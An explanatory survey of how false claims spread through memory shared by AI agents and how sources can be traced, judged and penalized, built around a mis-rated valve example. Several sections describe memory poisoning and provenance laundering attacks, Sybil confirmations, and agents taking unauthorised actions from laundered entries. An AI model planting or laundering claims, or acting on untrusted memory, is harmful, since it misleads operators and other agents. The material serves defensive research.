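# Attributing and penalizing sources of false information among AI agents that share knowledge

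## Shared memory among AI agents and how false claims spread through it

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for people with little supervision. Many now keep notes in shared stores, where other agents later read and act on them, so a single false statement can mislead a whole group. Holding the source of such a statement accountable means tracing where it came from, deciding whether it is false, and penalizing the source by taking away money, reputation, or permission to write to the store. The methods draw on older work, including the rating systems of online marketplaces, the deposits that blockchain networks require from their members, statistical techniques for learning from unreliable contributors, and the complaint and appeal procedures of social media companies.

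A *source* is any agent, tool, website, dataset or person that supplies a claim. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false and that an agent writes to memory or passes to another agent. A *shared memory* is a store that several agents can read and at least some of them can write to. The *operator* of an agent is the person or organisation that deploys it and can change or stop it.

### How an agent remembers

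*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model together with a harness, the surrounding software that manages the model's context, tools and memory. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Its context is the limited amount of text it can work on at a given moment. Anything the model needs from last week has to be put back into the context, so the harness keeps files.

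Chard and colleagues sort the contents of these files into traces of what happened, judgments drawn from those traces, and procedures. An agent that buys parts might store the trace "opened the reseller's page on Tuesday", the judgment "this valve withstands 400 °C" and the procedure "for hot steam lines, order this valve". The procedure relies on the temperature rating but doesn't state it, so if the rating is wrong, a search for "400 °C" will miss the procedure.

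The AI Village, a public experiment in which 27 agents pursue goals for eight hours a day, shows how such memory files change with use. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes how the agents update their memory. At the start of a session, an agent receives a prompt with its identity, tools, current goal, recent chat and memory file. It then takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions it must choose what to add to the memory file, and when the file grows too long, it writes a summary and continues from that. This process preserves conclusions better than doubts. Within a session, an agent can check an odd entry against its action log, but several summaries later only the conclusion remains, and the agent treats the matter as settled. Other agents can then adopt the conclusion, document it and base decisions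 on it.

Operators accept the risk because shared memory improves the agents' work. GitHub (2026) reported in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* that developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when its Copilot agents shared a memory, compared with 83% without it.

### A valve with the wrong rating

Suppose several manufacturing firms let their purchasing agents share a memory. Agent A, at one firm, writes that a certain valve is rated to 400 °C, but the maker's figure is 300 °C. Agent B, at another firm, reads the entry and paraphrases it in a new one, writing that the valve suits steam lines up to 400 °C. Agent C, at a third firm, finds two entries that agree and orders the valve for a line that runs at 350 °C, where it fails.

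C had two entries but only one observation behind them. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests built around this confusion. An agent that restates an entry it has retrieved adds agreement but no evidence. In the tests, agents that had only the shared memory to rely on repeated an uncontested falsehood almost every time.

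The route from A to C is also typical. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs of agent systems and finds a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its first visible symptom. In the most common pattern, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and an agent acted on it.

A false entry does more harm when the agent reading it can't find other evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of an agent working with text and images, and 80% of the distorted entries were still there at the end of the dialogue. These entries raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, and by 10 points when other records or stored images still supported the right answer. *MemDoctor* tested only a single agent. In a shared memory, C would look for other evidence and find B's paraphrase, which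 supports the wrong answer. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which planted falsehoods spread more readily among agents with a shared memory than among agents with separate ones.

### Who may write

Chard and colleagues classify memories by who may write to them, and so by how far the writers can trust one another. A private memory belongs to one agent. An organisational memory holds entries from agents under a single authority, usually one company. A community memory, such as the valve memory, combines entries from agents whose operators answer to no common authority. Current products differ considerably in how they handle wrong entries.

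Copilot keeps each user's personal preferences in a private memory, which the user can read and delete. A mistake there means that one person has to correct Copilot repeatedly. Facts about a repository, the store that holds a project's code, go into an organisational memory with stricter rules. According to GitHub's documentation, only the activity of people with write access can create such a fact. Each fact cites the lines of code that support it, and the agent checks those lines before using the fact. Facts that go unused for 28 days disappear, and repository owners can delete any of them by hand. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* notes that telling the agent to forget a stored fact only downvotes it, and the fact stays until someone deletes it in the settings.

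GitHub tested the citation check by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or non-existent code. In every case, the agents found the contradiction and stored a correction. This was a fairly easy test, since a false claim based on a slight misreading of a real citation would be harder to catch. The check also works only if the agent can quickly open a file that shows whether the claim is true, as it can with code. For the valve, the manufacturer's data sheet comes close, but nobody can look up how a particular valve will behave after a year on a steam line.

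Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers businesses memory stores that several agents can share, some with read-only access and others with write access. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, an audit log identifies the agent and session behind each entry, and developers can restore an earlier version or remove content from the history. The log would identify B as the writer of the paraphrase, but finding out where B got the figure would require looking through B's session. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a separate clean-up job that reads a store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing contradicted entries with the latest value. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one. The latest value may be wrong, though. If someone had entered 300 °C in March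 and A had entered 400 °C in April, the job would keep A's figure.

Tencent released Team Memory in August 2026 as an extension of its open-source memory software for agents. It turns a team's material into four kinds of asset: past conversations, a wiki that agents can query, a map of the team's code, and skills, which are procedures distilled from finished work. Assets start out private and can be made visible to one agent, to selected users and agents, or to the whole team. A console displays each asset's source, version and usage, and users can review a skill before they share it, according to Tencent Cloud's press release *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026). Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, found nothing in the documentation about correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already read and reused,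 or about settling a conflict between two agents' entries. The usage history might let a team list the agents that had read A's figure, but the team would have to decide what to do with the list.

Community memories are rarer and newer. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares shared memory with the common resources that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. It treats as central the rule for who may turn a candidate claim into common memory, on what evidence, and with what record of disagreement. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) describes a design, called cq by the AI company Mozilla.ai, with local, organisational and global tiers, in which a person must approve entries before they enter the global tier. Agents can confirm an entry or flag it as wrong. An entry's confidence score starts to fall after 90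 days without a fresh confirmation, and a newer entry can supersede it. When an entry is flagged or withdrawn in the global tier, the organisations that contributed to it are notified. C's firm had only read the valve entry, so it would get no notice and would learn of the problem at its next query, after the valve had been ordered.

Mozilla.ai has so far put off the hardest part, which is accepting contributions from outsiders. When it launched the hosted version announced in *cq exchange*, only Mozilla.ai could add to the public commons. Cairn, the rating service that Chard and colleagues built, accepts outside contributions, but it collects ratings of tools, data sources and agents rather than factual claims.

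### Error, staleness, carelessness and deceit

A's entry could have several explanations, and its wording would be the same under each. A may have misread a row of the maker's table, which is an honest error. The maker may have lowered the rating from 400 to 300 °C after A wrote the entry, making it stale. A may have repeated a reseller's page without opening the linked data sheet, which is careless repetition, as is B's paraphrase. Or the entry may be a deliberate deception because A's operator sells the valve and wants orders.

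A penalty deters deception if the operator expects to lose more than it gains from the lie, which means *pL* > *g*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the penalty and *g* is the gain. This is hard to ensure in practice because a determined liar works to keep *p* small.

A penalty deters carelessness if it makes checking worth the cost. Suppose opening the data sheet costs 5 cents in computation and cuts the share of wrong entries from 4% to 1%, and half of all wrong entries are discovered. If *L* is the penalty for each discovered error, checking saves the source money when 0.03 × 0.5 × *L* exceeds 5 cents, so any penalty above $3.33 is enough. Careless repetition is therefore a good target for penalties, because the source can reduce its errors at little cost.

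Honest error is a poorer target for penalties. The source that checks every entry still gets 1% of them wrong, and at a penalty of $3.33 it loses about 1.7 cents per entry to mistakes it could not avoid. An operator often earns nothing when other firms read its agent's entries, so even a small expected charge is a reason to stop contributing, which would deprive the shared memory of true entries as well as false ones.

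Penalties suit stale information worst of all, at least where nobody had a duty to keep the entry current, because A's claim was true when A wrote it. An expiry date would help more than a penalty, since agents are bad at noticing that information has gone out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models and memory systems on 400 conflict scenarios, and the best model reached 55.2% accuracy. Search doesn't filter out stale entries either, because they can remain highly relevant to the question (*PACMI*, 2026). They can also remain correct as history. For example, someone investigating last year's orders needs to know that the rating used to be 400 °C.

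A study of Moltbook, a social network for agents, gives some evidence on which of these faults is common. Chard and colleagues had a language model judge comments by 5,000 agents there. About a tenth of the agents fell into a low-quality band, and these scored 0.73 out of 1 for good faith but only 0.23 for quality of reasoning. The model flagged them mainly for low effort and self-promotion, and seldom for attacks. A skilful lie would have passed for good faith in a test like this, and a valve seller's agent would be engaged in self-promotion. Still, if shared memories attract the same mix of contributors, a penalty scheme will mostly deal with carelessness.

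### From record to repair

Dealing with the failed valve takes five tasks. Someone has to record where claims come from and how they change as agents pass them on (*provenance*), trace the failure to the responsible source and step (*attribution*), judge whether the claim was false and whether it calls for a penalty (*adjudication*), penalize the source, and repair the memory. Each task relies on the results of the one before it, so mistakes carry forward.

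If B's entry doesn't refer to A, the trace from C's order ends at B. The judge compares 400 °C with the data sheet and correctly finds B's claim false. B takes the whole penalty, and the clean-up removes B's paraphrase but leaves A's original for the next reader to copy. This happens even though every stage after recording worked correctly. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, call the missing link provenance collapse and list it among the main failures of shared memory, along with leaks, stale entries and unresolved contradictions. If each link has a 95% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, a trace over five links is complete only 77% of the time.

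A penalty requires something that can be reduced or taken away. Norms, reputation and law give people reasons for restraint, but agents do not yet have this "social fabric", as Bariach and Law (2026) call it in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*. Designers of agent systems have proposed two main substitutes. A *reputation score* is a number summarising a source's past conduct that others use to decide how far to rely on that source. A *stake* is money or another asset that a source deposits and can lose.

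In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates several identities to pose as many parties. For example, A's operator could set up ten more agents to confirm the 400 °C figure, then discard any that got caught. A *false positive* is a penalty or accusation against a source that did nothing wrong, such as an agent that correctly reported 400 °C for a different valve with a similar part number.

Repair has to cover everything that depends on the false claim, including B's paraphrase and any ordering rule that C derived from it. *PACMI* proposes keeping a graph of which entries depend on which, so that new evidence against one entry also casts doubt on the entries that depend on it. Even a simple correction can fail to enter the shared memory. Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that rejects near-duplicate entries immediately and checks for contradictions later. Its duplicate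 filter could reject a contradicting entry before the contradiction check ran. For example, a note giving the valve's rating as 300 °C could be rejected as a duplicate because it differs from A's entry by only one digit.

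## Recording where a claim came from

B's paraphrase contained no reference to A. A provenance record would have supplied the link. It stores each entry's writer, the channel through which the information arrived, the time, the earlier claims behind it and any edits. Software can fill in most of these fields, but the earlier claims are hard to list because agents rewrite almost everything they read.

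### The fields of a record

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on tracing what agents do. They recommend that every memory entry carry its type of source, time, author, supporting evidence, confidence and update history, along with the operation that turned the evidence into the entry. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, add a fingerprint of the original data and another of the context in which the agent wrote. For B's entry, the main fields could look like this:

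| Field | Value for B's entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Agent B | Listing everything else B wrote |
| Channel | Read from the shared memory | Seeing that B had not opened a data sheet |
| Time | One day after A's entry | Checking whether the maker changed the rating later |
| Parent claims | A's entry | Seeing that two entries rest on one observation |
| Edits | "Rated to 400 °C" became "suits steam lines up to 400 °C" | Finding where the meaning changed |

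The last row matters for assigning blame. A valve's suitability for a steam line depends on pressure as well as its temperature rating, so B's version could have been wrong even if A had been right. B would then have been the source of the error.

How much a parent link can be trusted depends on how it was recorded. The harness can log it when B retrieves A's entry, or B can declare it by citing A. If neither happens, a person or a model can infer it afterwards, as methods that assign blame from logs do. Wang and colleagues consider links declared by the agent itself the weakest kind, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on an entry it never mentions. Even a correct link establishes only that A's entry went into B's, not that A's entry supports what B wrote or that either entry is true.

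### What signatures and hash chains prove

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint. To sign a record digitally, the writer uses a secret key to compute a code from the record, which anyone with the matching public key can check. In MemLineage, the signature covers every other field, so the check would fail if someone later changed A's 400 to 300.

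Signatures protect single entries, but they don't stop someone from removing one unnoticed. A hash chain makes removals detectable by storing with each log entry the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain from there on. MemLineage uses a tree-shaped version, called a Merkle log, which lets a reader confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the rest. To delete an entry, the software adds a marker with the reason and keeps the original entry's fingerprint in the log.

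Both methods depend on people outside the log. Whoever controls the whole log can change an entry and rebuild the log from that point without being detected, unless others have kept a recent fingerprint to compare. A signature identifies only a key, so someone has to keep a register that ties keys to writers, and anyone who can change that register can reassign authorship.

With these methods, A's operator could not plausibly deny having written the entry, and an operator who can deny authorship is hard to penalize. Neither method tests whether a claim is true, so A's entry would pass every check and the log would preserve the wrong figure. Most systems do not yet offer these protections. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed did not report protection against later changes to the logs.

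Ouyang and Hou tested signatures with and without parent links in a scripted simulation. Signatures alone stopped every false entry from an unregistered writer, but none that arrived through an accepted route. They also missed every false entry that an agent produced by summarising an untrusted page, because the agent signed its summary properly. Adding parent links stopped all the attacks. Because the agents were scripted, this result shows only that the mechanism works as designed. In a small trial with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the undefended agent took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs, and the protected agent never took it.

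MemLineage's parent links can carry weights from 0 to 1, which a second language model can assign by judging how much each parent influenced the new entry. Distrust passes along a link only if its weight exceeds a threshold. In one simulation, the weight fell by 30% at each step, from 0.90 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, distrust would therefore not pass the fifth link. When no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage trusts the entry by default, so an attacker who can persuade the judging model to give low scores can get an entry derived from an untrusted source treated as trusted.

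### SuperLocalMemory and the agent that turns bad

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source memory store that runs on the user's own computer and serves several agents. Each entry has four provenance fields: the agent that created it, the protocol that agent used to connect, the agent's trust score at the time, and a list of all later changes with times and names. No field records the claims an entry was built from, so the store can list everything agent A wrote but not the entries agent B derived from it.

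Trust scores run from 0 to 1, and the system refuses writes and deletions from any agent below 0.3. Bhardwaj simulated an agent that behaved normally for 100 operations and then began writing contradictory content. By the end of 200 operations, its score had dropped from 0.902 to 0.249.

That signal is clear but comes late. If every bad write counted equally, the score would have crossed 0.3 only after about 77 of them. Those entries would still be in the store, and the earliest would have the highest trust scores, because the field keeps the score from the time of writing. The formula in the paper's design section differs from the one in the test. It also favours agents with a long history, because a contradictory write lowers a new agent's score by 0.02 but lowers the score of an agent with 100 earlier signals by only 0.01.

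The system also penalizes agents for contradicting the store, which they can do without being wrong. For example, an agent that corrected A's figure to 300 °C would contradict the store. None of the three simulated scenarios tested honest corrections.

### How an origin disappears

*Laundering* means making a claim from an untrusted source appear to come from a trusted one. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. First, the agent may read a web page and save a note in its own words, and the note later looks like the agent's own observation. Second, a trusted tool may repeat outside material. For example, a company's document search can work correctly and still return a file that a stranger wrote. Third, someone may plant several entries that make the same claim, so that a reader who counts entries sees agreement.

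An agent can launder a claim without bad intent, as B did by rephrasing A's figure. The claim itself can survive intact, as the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, but once the record of its origin is lost, no one can tell from the wording whether it was a web page's assertion, a user's preference or a company rule.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often summarising has this effect. They used cases from AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for testing agents against malicious content. They gave language models material from outside sources and asked for helpful memory entries, without asking the models to track sources. Depending on the model, 95.8% to 100% of the entries presented the outside material as the user's history, an established procedure or something similarly authoritative.

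Such an entry may have no effect for a long time. With one small model, 99% of the entries did not show their outside origin, but only 8% led the agent to take the unauthorised action in the follow-up task. Filtering by source after the summary did not change the success rate, because the entries no longer recorded their source.

### Labels that rewriting cannot raise

Louck proposes that the memory software label each entry when it is written, according to the channel through which it arrived, instead of judging it by its text or by links that depend on that text. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may justify consequential actions, such as payments or changes of settings. The agent's own notes may inform its work but can't justify such actions by themselves. Everything else is untrusted and can't authorize actions, though the agent may still mention it in an answer.

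The label then passes to everything an agent derives from the entry. A summary of an untrusted page is untrusted, however sensible it sounds. If a trusted tool receives untrusted input, its output is also untrusted. The software can apply this rule without inspecting the tool's internals because it only needs to check the input.

An untrusted value can lead to a consequential action only if two independent trusted parties confirm the value or the user approves that particular action. Each approval works once, for one tool, one value and one amount, so an attacker can't use it to pay someone else. Parties count as independent only if they have separate keys, separate administrators and no common source of data. For the valve, the maker's data sheet and a laboratory's own measurements would qualify, but a distributor's catalogue copied from the data sheet wouldn't count as independent confirmation.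 If nobody has recorded the copying, statistical methods can sometimes detect it from shared mistakes.

Louck states three theorems about a rule that no untrusted entry may cause a consequential action without those confirmations or that approval. The theorems concern a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming parties. A program called a model checker explored every state the model could reach.

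- **T1, insufficiency.** A defence that relies on an entry's content, or on a parent link that depends on the content, can fail. In the counterexample, an untrusted entry arrives, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on the paraphrase.
- **T2, necessity.** If the software doesn't fix the origin at the time of writing, the model reaches a state that breaks the rule.
- **T3, sufficiency.** With fixed and inherited labels, and with the two exceptions above as the only ways to raise them, none of the 3,270 reachable states breaks the rule.

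The small size of the model matters mostly for T3, because a counterexample in a small system also exists in any larger system that contains it. To extend T3, Louck argues, partly by machine and partly by hand, that no single step can break the rule, however many slots or sessions there are. T1 can apply only to defences that allow some actions, because a defence that blocks every action is perfectly safe.

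### The benchmark and its limits

Louck compared five approaches across eight language models from six companies. The figures are the shares of attacks that ended in the harmful action:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Following parent links | 0% | 47% |
| Controlling data flow within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's labels | 0% | 0% |

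All five permitted every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. Parent links did better than the other existing approaches against laundering because planted agreement didn't affect their results. In a further test with three models, a stricter version that blocked actions whenever the links were unclear also stopped the attacks through summaries. But 74% of the attacks through trusted tools still succeeded, and the stricter version blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin.

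These results follow largely from the rules Louck wrote to represent each kind of defence. For example, the single-session rule treats memory as clean, so it could not have done better than no defence. The 0% in the bottom row also follows from the design, if the labels are correct. The experiment shows that the design works in running agents without blocking confirmed actions, but it can't show how often a real deployment would label its channels correctly.

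Xu and colleagues tested how missing and false provenance data affected their own label-based system. Removing 20% of the data let no attacks through, but the success rate for legitimate tasks fell to 81%. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded. Missing labels therefore mainly hinder legitimate work if the software treats unlabeled information as untrusted, while false labels can let attacks through. Louck's confirming parties have a similar weakness. Compromising one of them let no attacks through, but compromising two independent ones let 67% through. Requiring three confirmations brought that rate back to zero.

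A correct origin label doesn't guarantee that the information is complete either. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a valve, then adds that it mustn't go on the hot line. A summary that keeps only the request would be correctly labeled as coming from the user, but it would omit the restriction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) requires the user's messages in full and in order before the agent may act, because origin labels alone don't reveal that a message is missing.

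In the valve example, the most serious limit is that Louck excluded memory shared between agents. C's firm can't observe the channel through which A got its figure, so it would have to accept a label from software at A's or B's firm, or from a common service that all three trust. It could instead treat all entries from other firms as untrusted, but then the shared memory could never justify an order without outside confirmation. The labels also wouldn't catch an error in the maker's own data sheet, which would be treated as fully authoritative.

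### Undoing a false claim

Once someone establishes that A's figure is wrong, the parent links show what else needs checking. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, programs that store each belief with the reasons for it. When a premise is withdrawn, the program also withdraws any belief that depended on it, unless that belief has other support. *PACMI* presents its dependency graph as a truth maintenance system for agents' memories. Withdrawing A's entry would remove B's and then C's ordering rule, unless C had also relied on a laboratory test at 400 °C. However, *PACMI*'s benchmark supplied the links in advance, and extracting them from ordinary text remains to be done.

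*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a precaution from databases, which distinguish writing a change from committing it. A new entry stays tentative until the software has checked its evidence, its dates, its conflicts with other entries and whether it depends on anything already withdrawn. If two equally authoritative sources disagree, the software *quarantines* the new entry, keeping it but hiding it from ordinary reads until a person decides. A note giving the valve's rating as 300 °C would then go to a person for a decision.

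When a committed entry proves false, MemTX follows the links to its descendants and treats each kind differently. It revokes beliefs, such as B's paraphrase. It quarantines summaries, such as a list of valves for hot lines, until someone rebuilds them from the surviving sources. It flags reversible actions, such as an open order, for cancellation, and logs irreversible ones, such as an installed valve, as damage it can't undo. An administrator can apply the same procedure to a whole source by selecting every entry with A in the writer field and revoking those entries along with their descendants.

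Li and colleagues checked about 5.5 million states of a reduced version of this protocol and found none in which an active belief depended on a revoked one. Earlier checking had exposed a defect in the rollback code. In 90 test cases that they wrote, switching off the rollback of descendants lowered task success by about eleven percentage points. MemTX scored highest with four of the five language models tested. With the fifth, GPT-5.5, a rival system to which they had added revocation scored 77.8%, against 75.6% for MemTX.

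This kind of repair is useful even when nobody has lied or made a mistake. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that check items such as software libraries before publishing them. A library passes its check because the digital key behind it is valid. Many conversations later, someone revokes the key, and the notice mentions only the key. Agents with a memory of plain facts published 62% of the items that had become invalid in this way, even though each memory had been correct when it was written. Their system, Tether, stores the exact versions each verdict depends on and marks the verdict as unsettled when one of them fails. Agents with Tether published 0.3% of the invalid items and made 37% fewer checks than agents that checked everything.

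Tether did much worse when the dependency and the verdict came up in separate conversations, publishing between 9.4% and 22.1% of the invalid items because its writer had missed some of the links. *TRACE* (2026) looks for unrecorded links by having a model list every entry that a new observation might affect, and then checking each against the original evidence. The check is necessary because an observation can share a topic with an entry without affecting it. For example, C's ordering rule depends on the valve's rating but not on its colour. Both steps rely on a model's judgment, so they will still miss some links.

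### B's missing link

MemTX can repair only what the record contains. In one group of harder tests, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. The software could block the copy if the agent declared where the content came from, but GPT-5.5 declared nothing, so the software had nothing to check. All nine systems compared, including MemTX, failed every one of these cases with every model. The same problem arises if B paraphrases A without naming it. Revoking A's entry then leaves B's in place, and C can still find it and order the valve.

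The shared memory handles both B's reads and B's writes, so it could record B's sources without waiting for B to declare them. If B retrieved A's entry and wrote its own two minutes later, the shared memory could record A's entry as a parent. MemLineage does something similar by default, treating whatever an agent has just retrieved as a possible parent of its next entry. This produces too many links. If B had read twenty entries, an error in any of them would cast doubt on B's. That is tolerable if the shared memory only marks B's entry as unsettled, as Tether would, since C then only has to check the data sheet. But these links would be a poor basis for a penalty, because nineteen of the twenty writers may have contributed nothing.

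A read log also misses anything that reached B by another path. B might have copied A's figure into its private memory a week earlier, or received it in a message from a fourth agent. None of the benchmarks catalogued in Wang and colleagues' tracing survey tests the whole chain from original evidence to final action, so there is little basis for estimating how often a link would go missing. When a link is missing, an investigator has to reconstruct it from whatever logs the firms have kept.

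## Finding which source caused a wrong answer

After the valve fails, C's firm has an order, two entries that supported it, and some logs. To find out who is responsible, the firm has to distinguish the agent that introduced the error from those that repeated it and any that should have caught it. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they mostly study it in teams of agents that work on one task for one operator, with a log of every message. Attribution is harder when several firms share a memory, so it would probably be less accurate for the valve failure than in these studies.

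### The decisive error

Most later work uses the definition of a *decisive error* from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). An agent's mistaken action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one makes the run succeed, when earlier steps stay the same and later steps adjust to the change. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, *τ* the original run, and *τ*(*i*,*t*) the run in which agent *i* acts correctly at step *t*. The pair (*i*,*t*) is decisive if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*(*i*,*t*)) = 0. If a run contains several such pairs, the definition uses the earliest.

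If A had written 300 °C, B would have paraphrased 300 °C and C would not have ordered the valve for a line at 350 °C, so A's mistake is decisive. C's mistake is also decisive, since C could have opened the data sheet before ordering. B's mistake is decisive if C orders only when two entries agree, but not if A's entry alone would have persuaded C. In either case, A gets the blame because its mistake came first.

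Applying the definition takes judgment, because someone has to decide what the correct action was and what the other agents would have done next. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures, a collection they named Who&When. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Some failures have no decisive error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined customer-service agents whose work changes a database, so software can check after each step whether the goal is still reachable. They looked for the earliest change that made the goal unreachable and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), though the share varied from 0% to 87% across the agents and tasks they compared. In the other failures, the agent had usually just given up. Similarly,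 an outdated entry in a shared memory can lead to a wrong order even though no agent wrote anything false.

### Origins, carriers and checkers

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the origin of an error, the carriers that pass it on, and the symptom that reveals it. It treats a later wrong step as a carrier unless that step adds a new error, substantially changes the old one, or makes an important decision of its own. Here, A is the origin and C's order leads to the symptom. B is a carrier unless an investigator counts its change of wording as a new error.

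Now suppose that C's firm has another agent, D, which must check every rating against the data sheet before an order goes out, and that D let this order through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, A is still to blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would blame D, because it looks for the step at which failure became inevitable, and a run can still recover as long as a later agent has the job of catching the error.

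The rule that blames A shows where false information entered the memory, while the rule that blames D shows C's firm which of its own controls to fix. The first is more useful for penalizing sources, because under the second A would escape a penalty whenever a buyer had a bad checker.

Other researchers don't look for a single culprit. *TRAIL*, a collection of annotated logs, marks every error in a run, as *DCFA* (2026) points out, and *AgentErrorBench* marks the mistake that set off a cascade. Naagarajan and Streif counted the errors in 143 of *TRAIL*'s logs and found more than one in 81% of them, with an average of four. *ASCon* (2026) defines the correct diagnosis as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and kinds of failure. This would suit a penalty scheme well, since the scheme could penalize agent A for misreading a table and agent B for repeating a figure without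 checking it.

Experts disagree about which step caused a failure even when they work from the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently annotated 289 logs and differed on the step in up to about 60% of cases. They could disagree because they had different ideas of what a good agent would have done. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Firms that share a memory will have such differences too, and each will prefer the rule that blames someone else, so they need to agree on a rule before the first failure.

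### Reading the log

The cheapest approach is to give a language model the log and ask it who made the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of doing this:

- **Whole log.** The model reads everything at once and names an agent and a step.
- **Stepwise.** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

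GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was best at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole log at once, getting 53.5% right on average. But it found the decisive step less often this way than random guessing would have. It was best at finding that step when it read the log one step at a time, but it still got only 14.2% right, and it named the right agent only about a third of the time. Binary search scored between the two. This is probably because judging an agent's role requires an overview, while finding one wrong sentence requires close reading, which models do badly in long texts. In the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

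Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same task. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs. The test set was so small that a single long run changes the long-run figures by 3.6 percentage points. The study also found that small open models had more information than their answers showed. For one of them, the best prompt found 14% of the decisive steps in short runs, while a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations found 48%.

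The content of the log also matters. Who&When contains only what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues collected TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures whose logs also contain everything each agent had received and how it was set up. Their best method without re-running anything was an agent that searches the log as needed. When given the right answer to the task, it named the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Without the right answer, it managed 59.1% and 26.1%. Looking up the valve's true rating before tracing the error therefore helps.

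When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and set-up from the log, accuracy fell to 54% for identifying the agent responsible and 17% for identifying the step, even with the right answer supplied. C's firm is in much the same position, because it can see what A and B wrote to the shared memory but not what they had read beforehand.

Early errors are the hardest to find. In one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the method located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the run, but only 8% of those in the first third. A false memory entry is usually an early error, because other agents have to read it and act on it before anything goes wrong.

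### Re-running with a change

A more direct test is to restore the state before the suspected step, change that step, and let the agents continue. Chen and colleagues found that adding these re-runs raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, but hardly changed accuracy in identifying the responsible agent.

A re-run can mislead because agents behave inconsistently and may succeed on a second attempt for unrelated reasons. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this with a placebo. They restore a simulated back office to its state before the chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. They repeat this with the agent's original action and subtract that success rate from the first. The placebo was necessary because 27.7% of continuations succeeded when they restarted failed runs at random steps without correcting anything.

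Canale and Soulis asked 13 recent models to diagnose 62 failures and propose one corrected action for each. Corrections from the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. For five of the failures, no model proposed a correction that worked.

These scores measure how well a correction repairs a run, not which source caused the error. About half of the proposed corrections made the agent read something it had skipped. In the valve case, making C open the data sheet would fully repair the run, even though A introduced the error. To test A's role, an investigator would have to restore the memory to its state before A's entry, correct the entry, and run B and C again. But B belongs to another firm, which may have changed its model since or may refuse to help.

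The diagnoses were also unstable. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna about the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. A penalty based on one such diagnosis would fall on a different step in about a quarter of cases if the model were asked again.

### Auditing each handoff

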